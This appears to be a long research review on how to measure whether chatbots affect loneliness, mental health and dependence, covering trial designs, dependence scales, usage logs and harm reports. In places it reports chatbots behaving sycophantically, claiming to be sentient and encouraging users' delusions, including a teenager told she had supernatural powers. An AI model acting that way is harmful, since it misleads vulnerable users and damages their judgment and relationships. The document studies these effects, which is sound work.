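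The most favourable results come from a study with no comparison group, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, where some of the researchers work. Within ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 SD and anxiety by 0.79 SD. By convention 0.8 is a large effect, but the study enrolled people because their scores were high, so regression to the mean would have lowered the average even if the chatbot had done nothing.

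*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines trials with control groups. It puts the benefit for depression at 0.40 SD (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62), based on ten trials with 1,301 people. For anxiety, which eight of the trials measured, the benefit was 0.03 SD (−0.09 to 0.15). The chatbots and patients in these trials differ from those that Hull and colleagues studied, so control groups don't explain the whole gap between 0.79 and 0.03. But the gap does show that a large fall in anxiety is weak evidence of benefit unless we know how far anxiety would have fallen anyway.

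The table sets out what a chatbot's apparent benefit includes under each kind of comparison.

| Chatbot users compared with | What the difference includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves before | The chatbot, plus recovery and everything else that happened | Hull and colleagues |
| People on a waiting list | The chatbot, plus the daily routine and the hope of improvement | Therabot |
| People with another daily task | What the chatbot adds to having a task | Guingrich and Graziano |
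| Users of another chatbot | Only the features that differ | Fang and colleagues |
| People texting a person | How the chatbot compares with company | The British Columbia trial |

The comparison group is only one reason Therabot looks better than Sam. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms and therefore more room to improve, while most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. The trials also measured different things, and a chatbot could relieve depression without making anyone less lonely.

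Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 people to use a therapy chatbot, use ChatGPT, or only fill in the questionnaires. Comparing the three groups separates the effect of using any chatbot from what the therapy adds, although with about 62 people per group the margin of error is roughly 0.35 SD. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a larger trial, which compared an AI therapy app with a digital workbook in 540 people. This comparison shows what the AI adds to written exercises.

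Control groups can also reveal benefits that users would miss. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, in which students with the app maintained some positive feelings better than students without it. A student whose cheerfulness stayed level all term might reasonably conclude that the app had done nothing for her, because she couldn't see the decline she had avoided. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings.

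### What participants know

In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one, so nobody knows who is getting the drug. Researchers can do something similar when they compare two versions of a chatbot. But when the control group is on a waiting list or keeping a journal, participants know whether they have the chatbot and can form a view about how they ought to feel.

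This opens the way to demand effects. Suppose that one in ten people in a chatbot group reports being a full standard deviation less lonely than she is, because she thinks that is what the researchers hope to hear. The group's average falls by

0.10 × 1 = 0.10 SD

and the chatbot appears to reduce loneliness although nobody's loneliness has changed. That is the same size as the effect that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. It doesn't follow that their finding was a demand effect, but an effect this small doesn't need much help from obliging participants.

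As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues had their control group give up AI too, but only for a day, so people in both groups could see themselves as taking part in a study of quitting. This probably made the hypothesis harder to guess, and it gave the control group less reason to feel left out. But people who go without AI for two weeks still know that they have done something demanding, and may look for signs that it made them feel better. Those who complied for the two weeks also earned a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 in the control group, and the extra money might itself have improved their mood, for example by paying for dinners with friends.

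The follow-up partly checks participants' self-reports against usage records. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group. ChatGPT records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference. Participants may have overstated how much they had cut back. However, the records cover only ChatGPT, and the estimate from them is too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as the reported one.

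Demand effects are a less convincing explanation when a trial finds no effect. The British Columbia researchers thought Sam might help as much as a human partner, and made Sam as supportive as they could. Students who guessed this and wanted to please them would have reported less loneliness after two weeks with Sam. Students could still have hidden a benefit if they found it slightly embarrassing to be comforted by software.

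Random assignment also doesn't improve the questions. Comparing the groups largely cancels out answering habits they share, but not any greater candour among the chatbot users. Researchers can rely less on such answers by recording what people do, as with the students who exchanged contact details and the ChatGPT records.

Dropout can make randomised groups less comparable. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the break, but only 74.3% of the control group did, perhaps because the larger bonus kept people interested. If the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the control group would appear lonelier than it should, and the trial would overstate the benefit of the break. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar results when they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, which is reassuring,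 though such corrections have limits.

The trials were also short. Conversations in the British advice trial lasted 20 minutes, the students texted for two weeks, the Replika users chatted for three weeks and the OpenAI–MIT participants for four. Even a month may be too short to detect a gradual loss of friends, and a benefit measured in that time may come from novelty and fade later.

Most participants were also reasonably well, partly because researchers have good reason not to assign a chatbot to someone in crisis. But people who are rarely lonely can't become much less lonely, and an average for healthy adults is weak evidence about the distressed users who worry clinicians most. Luettgau and colleagues make this point about their own trial, in which a safety filter also removed potentially harmful advice before participants could see it.

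### When people don't do as they are told

Participants in a randomised trial may not do what researchers ask them to do. An *encouragement design* allows for this by randomising only the invitation. For example, researchers might offer a randomly chosen half of a large group free access to a chatbot, with a weekly reminder, and leave the other half alone.

Suppose that 40% of the invited people start using the chatbot and none of the others do. A month later, the invited group's mood is 0.04 SD better on average. This *intention-to-treat* effect compares everyone who received the invitation with everyone who did not, whatever they went on to do. If the chatbot did nothing for the 60% who never opened it, the whole improvement must have come from the 40% who did:

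0.04 = 0.40 × effect on those who took it up + 0.60 × 0

effect on those who took it up = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 SD

The calculation uses only the two groups that random assignment created. Comparing the mood of the 40% directly with everyone else's would be simpler, but that comparison would not be randomised. People who accept a free chatbot may be lonelier, more curious or less busy than people who ignore it.

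It does depend on some assumptions:

- *The invitation changes mood only by getting people to use the chatbot.* If the weekly reminder itself cheered everyone in the invited group by 0.02 SD, only 0.02 would be left for the chatbot, and the effect on those who took it up would be 0.05, half the original estimate.
- *The invitation puts nobody off.* A person who would have used a chatbot on her own but refuses because a researcher suggested it would spoil the arithmetic.
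- *The groups don't affect each other.* If invited users spend less time with uninvited friends, the friends' mood may change as well.

The divisor is the difference in use between the groups. If 10% of the uninvited people had used the chatbot anyway, the invitation would have raised use by only 30 percentage points, and the effect would be 0.04 / 0.30, or about 0.13 SD.

Dividing by 0.40 also multiplies the uncertainty by 2.5. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 would be about 0.01 to 0.07, which becomes 0.03 to 0.17 for the people who took up the chatbot. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, a trial needs nearly 10,000 people per group, far more than any of the trials above had.

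The result applies to *compliers*, people who use the chatbot if invited and otherwise don't. It doesn't apply to people who would never try one, or to Ruth, who was using hers before anyone invited her to.

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* describes a five-week study with a similar design. The researchers encouraged 89 people to use ChatGPT or one of three other AI tools for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. This design supports the calculation only if researchers choose at random whom to encourage. Otherwise, the two groups may have differed from the start.

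For people like Ruth, researchers can randomise a *temporary stop*, as Zhao and colleagues did. The same arithmetic applies. Among the people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% had kept off AI for the whole period. If the others had got nothing out of the break, the effect on those who complied would be

−0.10 / 0.81 = −0.12 SD

But someone who abstained until the twelfth day and then asked ChatGPT for a recipe had most of a two-week break, and probably most of its effect. The true figure for full compliers is therefore likely closer to −0.10.

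People who temporarily stop using AI have experienced life with and without it, so their accounts should be better informed than most. When the two-week group described how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the responses mentioned improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a mixed or worse experience. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, though people can easily fail to notice which conversations AI has replaced. These accounts are still before-and-after judgments, and some of the people who mentioned improvement might have had a sociable two weeks even if they had kept using AI.

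Stopping use of a chatbot also doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting. Ruth might be miserable for the first few evenings because she misses the habit, which would make the chatbot look more beneficial than it is. If she has lost two friends because of a year of chatting, putting her phone away for a fortnight won't bring them back, so the trial would miss most of the harm.

A trial that asks people to stop using a chatbot can include only those who agree to stop. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and found 1,250 who met all their conditions, including a willingness to give up AI for $40 a week. The selection was far steeper in an earlier study in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) quotes the researchers' figures for Facebook, where they invited 10.6 million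 users, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, and 19,857 ended up in the main analysis, fewer than one in 500 of those invited. The people who never clicked may include many who would hardly miss Facebook and others who could not imagine a week without it.

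## How can dependence be measured if users may not see it?

People who can't imagine a week without a chatbot are likely to turn down a trial that asks them to stop using one, so researchers also need ways to measure dependence in people who are still using chatbots. To judge whether users are dependent, researchers have to find out both how much they want the chatbot and how much it benefits them.

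A user could be wrong both about whether a chatbot helps her and about why she uses it. If she enjoys her evening chats, she will probably say that they do her good, but she may be no better off a month later. She will probably also say that she chats because she chooses to. If she opens the app every night after washing up, she may want to talk, or she may be acting out of habit. A habit like this doesn't feel like a compulsion, and she will be able to give a reason for chatting even if habit is the real cause.

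Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested how easily such a habit can start, using small tasks like adding 27 and 56. They randomly assigned people to do two tasks either alone or with a chatbot, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also more likely to think it was faster, although in a related experiment easy tasks took about ten seconds longer with the chatbot. Many would presumably have said they used it to save time, when part of the reason was that the researchers had just made them use it. A carry-over of a few minutes isn't dependence, though, and some people may just have got used to the chat window.

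In another of these experiments, people used AI for 47% of the tasks, while a separate group said they would prefer to use it for 33%. Because the groups were separate, the gap doesn't show that any individual misjudged herself. A person may also sincerely prefer to do her own sums and still use the chatbot when it is on the screen.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. If Ruth wants to use the chatbot more and more but enjoys it less, enjoyment no longer explains why she keeps coming back.

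A user who wants to use a chatbot but doesn't enjoy it isn't necessarily dependent on it. Someone with diabetes wants her insulin and doesn't enjoy injecting it, but this isn't concerning because insulin does her so much good. Researchers who measure how much users like and want a chatbot therefore also have to measure how much it benefits them.

### What dependence scales ask

Researchers usually measure dependence with a questionnaire. The one in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes statements such as "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life". It also includes reversed statements, which help counter people's tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. But a user can only judge whether the AI is indispensable if she knows how she would cope without it.

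In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) compared existing dependence scales with people's own sense of being dependent. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent. Yet overall, these 74 scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. The table gives the median answers to four statements from the scales, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

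| Statement | Scale | Felt dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I always need AI chatbots to be available" | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |

Answers to these four statements correlated at .39 to .50 with how dependent people said they were, so the scales ranked people in roughly the right order. But counting only those who agreed with the statements would have identified few dependent users, while one in four said they were dependent when asked directly.

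Part of the explanation is that the participants meant something different by dependence from what the scales measure. The scales draw on addiction research and cover distress and emotional need. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship-related reasons. Others described relying on chatbots to think for them, including a student who "completely depended on AI" to pass a maths class. Such a student may feel no distress at being without ChatGPT during the summer holidays.

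The direct question isn't a reliable standard either. Participants had defined AI dependence in their own words, so each could apply a different definition. People who enjoy a chatbot and think it helps them may not see themselves as dependent, even if they rely on it heavily.

Users who have tried to stop using a chatbot are better able to judge whether they depend on it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes posts by teenagers who recognized they had a problem and felt sad, anxious or incomplete when they tried to quit Character.AI. We can't tell from these posts how common this is, because people who quit easily have little reason to write about it.

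### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment on liking and wanting. The researchers varied how much a chatbot tried to befriend its users. An AI model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they found a pattern of numbers, called a *steering vector*, that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to those lists and less so when subtracted. They used it to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest joked, professed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. Users can often talk a chatbot out of its written instructions, but in tests they had little success changing how the steered model behaved.

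The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults for the main trial and paid them to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal topics or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All but the last two rows are in points out of 100.

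| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
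| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Warm chatbots were more engaging than cold ones, but much of this advantage faded. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by about as much. The mood benefit also faded.

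Measures of wanting, by contrast, rose. *Separation distress*, Kirk and colleagues' term for sadness at the end of the week's conversations, was higher with the warm chatbots. Across all versions it rose by an average of 1.9 points a week during the month, slightly faster with the warmer ones.

This increase is weaker evidence than it seems, because it came mostly from the final week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks, the conversations would resume on Monday, but in the fourth they were ending for good, which could have made participants sadder even if they wanted the chatbot no more than before. The 6.0-point difference between warm and cold chatbots doesn't have this problem, since everyone's conversations ended at the same time.

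The findings on health are more solid. The intervals rule out all but very small advantages of warm chatbots over cold ones, but they don't rule out a benefit shared by all the versions. The researchers found that people who discussed personal topics came to rely on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, by 8.6 points, and ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than that group (−0.06 SD). Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed politics had better emotional health, and people who discussed personal topics had about the same. This suggests that the personal-topics group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, but participants were not randomly assigned to the studies.

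### Who wanted it more and liked it less?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. They measured liking by combining ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and they measured wanting as separation distress.

| | Wanting went up | Wanting went down |
|---|---|---|
| Liking went up | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking went down | 23.0% | 18.1% |

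The researchers describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency formation, which isn't a diagnosis. The figure is a share of everyone in the trial, including people who debated politics with the coldest chatbot. The classification used only the direction of a person's changes, so even tiny changes could place someone in this group.

A figure near 23% could also arise if liking and wanting had nothing to do with each other. Liking went down for 41.1% of people and wanting went up for 68.2%. If the two were unrelated, the share who showed both would be

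0.411 × 0.682 = 0.28, or 28%

The actual share was lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together. The final week probably also added to the 68.2%, because it raised separation distress just as the month ended.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this group, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot and those who discussed politics with a cold one. Companion apps are more like the warm, personal combination. So the trial gives reasonable evidence that warm, personal chats make this pattern more common, but not that they lead nearly a quarter of users toward dependence.

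### Saying goodbye

Separation distress, reliance on the chatbot and the intention to seek AI companionship are all measured by self-report, which can mislead even in a randomised trial. For example, if a chatbot says it has feelings, users might think it cold to say they won't miss it.

Kirk and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Both choices paid the same, but saying goodbye took longer. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who finished immediately. The distress ratings were therefore somewhat related to what people did, though people who had just said they were sad may have felt they ought to say goodbye.

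On average, however, warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. People said goodbye most often to a moderately warm chatbot, but the coldest version also got a fair number of goodbyes. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some had hoped it would finally be friendly.

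People can also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. Few of them could have become attached that quickly. The month-long group's higher rate is consistent with growing attachment, but again, participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

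The test is also mild, since a farewell takes only a few minutes. The trial couldn't show whether people would seek out the chatbot on their own, because participants were paid to talk to it every weekday. Researchers could find out by leaving the chatbot available after the last payment and counting how many participants come back.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

The warmer versions in that trial were probably also more sycophantic, because the steering vector increased sycophancy in separate tests. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied sycophancy directly. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no chatbot or discussed topics such as relationships and personal habits every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Experiments with single conversations can show that sycophancy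 shifts judgment, but not whether people come to prefer a sycophantic chatbot to their friends.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than users of the neutral one did, and this feeling grew even though the chatbot retained nothing between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between those two ratings was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller than among users of the neutral chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral chatbot's users were, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others.

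Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users were less satisfied, even if their social lives hadn't changed, because a chatbot that understands people effortlessly raises the standard by which they judge their friends. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by other people, but the gap was only 0.13 for the sycophantic one. Such a change in standards would be a response shift. In most studies that is a nuisance, but here it may be the harm itself, since someone who finds her friends disappointing may eventually stop calling them. The trial was too short to show whether this happens.

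Wanting to consult a chatbot again doesn't show dependence, since someone who gets good advice from it has every reason to return. But in a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral and challenging ones as the one they most wanted to continue talking to. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. Feeling understood has some benefit, but people can easily mistake it for getting good advice.

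### What do usage logs add?

Chatbots log every conversation, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a thesis that compares survey answers with donated logs, found that self-reports give a workable estimate of how much people use ChatGPT, while the logs add detail about how they use it.

People's accounts of how they use a chatbot can be far from accurate. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 17% of the students given access to AI said they had used it to draft responses, but the logs showed that 29% had. For editing, the figures were 14% and 23%. Students also underreported using AI to explain concepts, at 46% compared with 56% in the logs. That use is less embarrassing, so some of the underreporting may have been due to forgetfulness rather than shame.

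In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to dependence, how often people ask a chatbot to judge or decide for them. They sorted requests for help with judgments and decisions into eight types. Half of these treat the chatbot as an oracle, as when users ask "Am I being unreasonable?" instead of what different people might think of what they did, or ask for a decision instead of a list of options. The researchers then compared the self-reports of 52 people with 140,834 messages from their own ChatGPT or Claude histories.

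Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent type of request, while guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Their errors also tended to be flattering. Participants ranked an oracle type near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time when it was among their three most frequent, compared with 19% for the other types. One participant had not realised how often they relied on AI "to tell me what to think or do".

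Some of the mismatch may exist because participants and researchers understood the categories differently. Nearly all participants accepted the analysis once they saw it, but people may be inclined to accept a detailed report based on their own data. The sample was also small and unusual. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 donated their records.

Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages from the three-week sycophancy study. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.4% of those to the neutral one, which fits the self-reports. But they also made up 5.5% of messages to the challenging chatbot. A chatbot that contradicts its users can apparently get as many of these requests as one that agrees with them, perhaps because users who are contradicted keep pressing for a verdict.

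### Can software recognise dependence?

Researchers can't read millions of conversations themselves, so they use *classifiers*, programs that assign each message or conversation to a category. The Harvard Gazette (2025) describes a study in which an AI model sorted nearly a million ChatGPT messages by purpose, and the researchers checked its results against human judgments. Survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do, so *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines a survey of users with classifiers that check their conversations for emotional content.

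A classifier can be only as good as the definition it uses. In the oracle study, the AI model agreed with each of two human experts on 72% to 74% of a test sample. That is respectable for nine categories (the eight types plus "none"), especially as the experts often disagreed with each other. But the task was to judge what a message asked for, which is in the text, whereas dependence also involves what would happen if the user couldn't send the message.

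Even a good classifier can mislead when what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are dependent, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag

0.90 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 18 + 49 = 67

users, of whom only 18, or 27%, are dependent. A company that reported the 67 would overstate dependence more than threefold. One that sent them all a warning would mostly be warning the wrong people.

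### Why hours of use are not dependence

The time people spend using a chatbot is much easier to measure than how much they want to use it, but the heaviest users are not necessarily the dependent ones. A programmer may use a chatbot for eight hours a day because her job requires it and never think of it at weekends. Someone else may use it for ten minutes a day, a few seconds at a time, but be unable to answer a text message without asking it first.

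The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that people can differ in how much they want a chatbot even when they use it equally. Everyone was supposed to talk for five to ten minutes each weekday, yet people with warm chatbots reported more separation distress. In the OpenAI–MIT trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for people assigned text, but the revised paper reports no significant effect of the assigned version on dependence.

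How often people use a chatbot may indicate dependence better than how long each session lasts. Milton and colleagues found that participants who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly distinguish the two groups. These were self-reports too, and people may call themselves dependent simply because they use a chatbot often.

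Some American states require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. Someone who spends a Sunday writing a story with a chatbot would get such a warning, but someone who checks every decision with one in two-minute conversations, twenty times a day, would not.

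## When is a user's report good evidence, and which design suits which question?

In trials of whether a chatbot made people lonelier, researchers measured loneliness by asking participants how lonely they felt. Random assignment and timed prompts let researchers infer more from the answers, but nobody has found a measure that can replace self-reports.

The numbers people choose do carry information. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from yearly surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted moving, separating, changing jobs or going into hospital the following year. In nine of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted better than a set of facts such as income, education and household size. Some margins were tiny (for German house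 moves, 9.1% of the variation explained compared with 8.9%), but it is impressive that one number did as well as all those facts. The link also held when the researchers compared people with themselves in other years, so it doesn't arise just because discontented people move more.

A low rating is therefore a sign that someone may leave, though it doesn't show what made them unhappy. These ratings were also of homes and jobs, rather than of mood on a single evening.

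Users are also the best source on what a chatbot means to them. Two people might type "good night, my love" to a chatbot, one sincerely and the other as a line in a story she is writing. Their logs would be identical, but each could explain what she meant, even if she didn't know how her life would have gone without the chatbot.

### Harms that nobody thought to measure

A trial can compare groups only on the outcomes its designers thought of, so unexpected harms tend to appear first in users' accounts. In October 2002, a BBC documentary about paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in Britain as Seroxat, drew 1,374 emails. *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs* (Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues, 2002) compared them with the Yellow Cards on which British health professionals reported suspected side effects. The emails contained 92 references to thoughts of violence or self-harm, compared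 with two in the Yellow Cards. Many people also described electric shocks in the head when they stopped taking the drug. The regulator had received 52 reports of these shocks but had filed them under "paraesthesia", a general term for tingling and numbness.

Medawar and colleagues call the emails highly skewed, so they can't be used to estimate how common these problems were. But the reports of shocks are a good example of causal reports worth taking seriously, because the sensation was unusual, it often began within a day or two of a missed dose, and few other things in a person's life could explain it. Even so, many users hadn't connected their symptoms with the drug until they read other people's accounts, and some doctors had told them their anxiety was coming back.

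Professionals still miss things that patients report. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a review in which healthcare providers' voluntary reports omitted about 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported.

Users' remarks can also point to a fault that their ratings hide. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users who tried it before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company relied on the ratings and released the update, but began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

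The testers had an easier job than Ruth because they were describing the chatbot, not its effect on them. Testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates that turn out fine, so a remark like this is only a reason to investigate.

### What 185 accounts can show

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through a web form. Users wrote 95 of them about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90 about someone else. Working in pairs, raters with clinical experience found delusional beliefs in 102 accounts (55.1%), most often a belief that the AI was conscious. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

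| Mentioned in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Intensive use | 14.7% | 31.1% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Users and their families can see different things. A man may report a world-changing discovery that his wife would describe as a delusion. She can see that he types all night, which counts as intensive use, but only he knows that he has tried to stop and can't, which is closer to what the researchers meant by compulsive use. Relatives also rarely read the chats, so they may not know what the chatbot encouraged.

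But the two columns describe different cases. The people in the first-hand accounts were younger (median age 30, compared with 38), used chatbots for companionship more often, and included 12 of the 13 people under 18. All eight reports of recovery were also first-hand. The same gap could appear because of who fills in the form, even if a user and his wife would describe his case identically. A man still convinced of his discovery sees no harm to report, so his case reaches the researchers only if his wife writes in. Families may also write mainly about the most conspicuous cases.

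The forms also contributed to the differences between first-hand and second-hand accounts. Users mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis in 54.7% of first-hand accounts, while others mentioned one in only 8.9% of second-hand accounts, but the second-hand form didn't ask about diagnoses. It did ask directly whether the person had become isolated, which may have raised the 84.4% figure for isolation. Relatives could tick "addictions" as a harm, so the low figure for compulsive use isn't simply due to the form not asking about it.

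In most accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this followed OpenAI's sycophantic update and a new memory feature, though the timing may just reflect growing use. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the update alone can't explain six months of cases. The form also opened in August 2025, and people were more likely to report something recent.

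Chat logs can confirm part of such a story. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Interviews supported many of the users' accounts, and journalists had confirmed some of the events. The logs are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but they can't show whether these users would have become delusional anyway. The study excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so it also can't show how often similar conversations do no harm. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

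None of this gives a rate. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre and found 28 whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, or about 1 in 7,700. The search could find a case only if a clinician had learned about the chatbot and written it down, so it probably missed some. The figure also doesn't apply to the general public, most of whom aren't psychiatric patients.

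### Asking friends and family

Researchers could learn more about a case by asking both the user and someone close to her. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that people would be the best judges of their own hidden traits, and that others would be better judges of traits people badly want to have. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the test, in which 165 volunteers took an IQ test, joined a group discussion and gave a stressful speech. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity, and even strangers could judge how extroverted they were. Ruth's sister may therefore notice that Ruth has become short-tempered before Ruth does, but Ruth knows better whether she herself is lonely.

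*Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults* found a similar split among memory-clinic patients. Relatives reported more impulsive behaviour than the patients did, but there was no significant difference on mood. Overall, the two sets of ratings were only weakly to moderately correlated. Some of these patients had cognitive impairment, so they may have had less insight than most chatbot users.

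Relatives can't report chatbot use they don't know about. In *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents. While 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and about three in ten weren't sure. This ignorance can be useful, because a father who doesn't know about his daughter's chatbot use can still report that she has stopped seeing her friends, without his opinion of chatbots affecting his answer. Researchers should ask him about her behaviour rather than its cause, since neither of them can observe Y(0), how she would have behaved without the chatbot.

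Informants, such as parents, matter most when a user can't give a reliable account. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and hadn't been sleeping, so the cause is uncertain even with both her parents' account and the chat log.

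At least one large trial of a chatbot has used informants. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested a coaching app with 1,523 people who wanted to change something about their personality. Users talked to the app's chatbot twice a day for three months, according to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*. People who wanted to increase a trait, such as conscientiousness, reported a change of 0.52 SD, while their friends, relatives and partners reported a change of 0.35 SD. People who wanted to decrease a trait reported a change of −0.58 SD, while their informants reported −0.22 SD, which was not statistically significant.

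The participants may have flattered themselves, or the observers may have missed changes that happened in private. Observers who knew about the coaching may also have been looking for an improvement. The control group got the app after one month, so there was no untreated group for the full three months. Still, the observers' ratings make it harder to argue that the participants had merely learned to describe themselves differently.

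### Matching the design to the question

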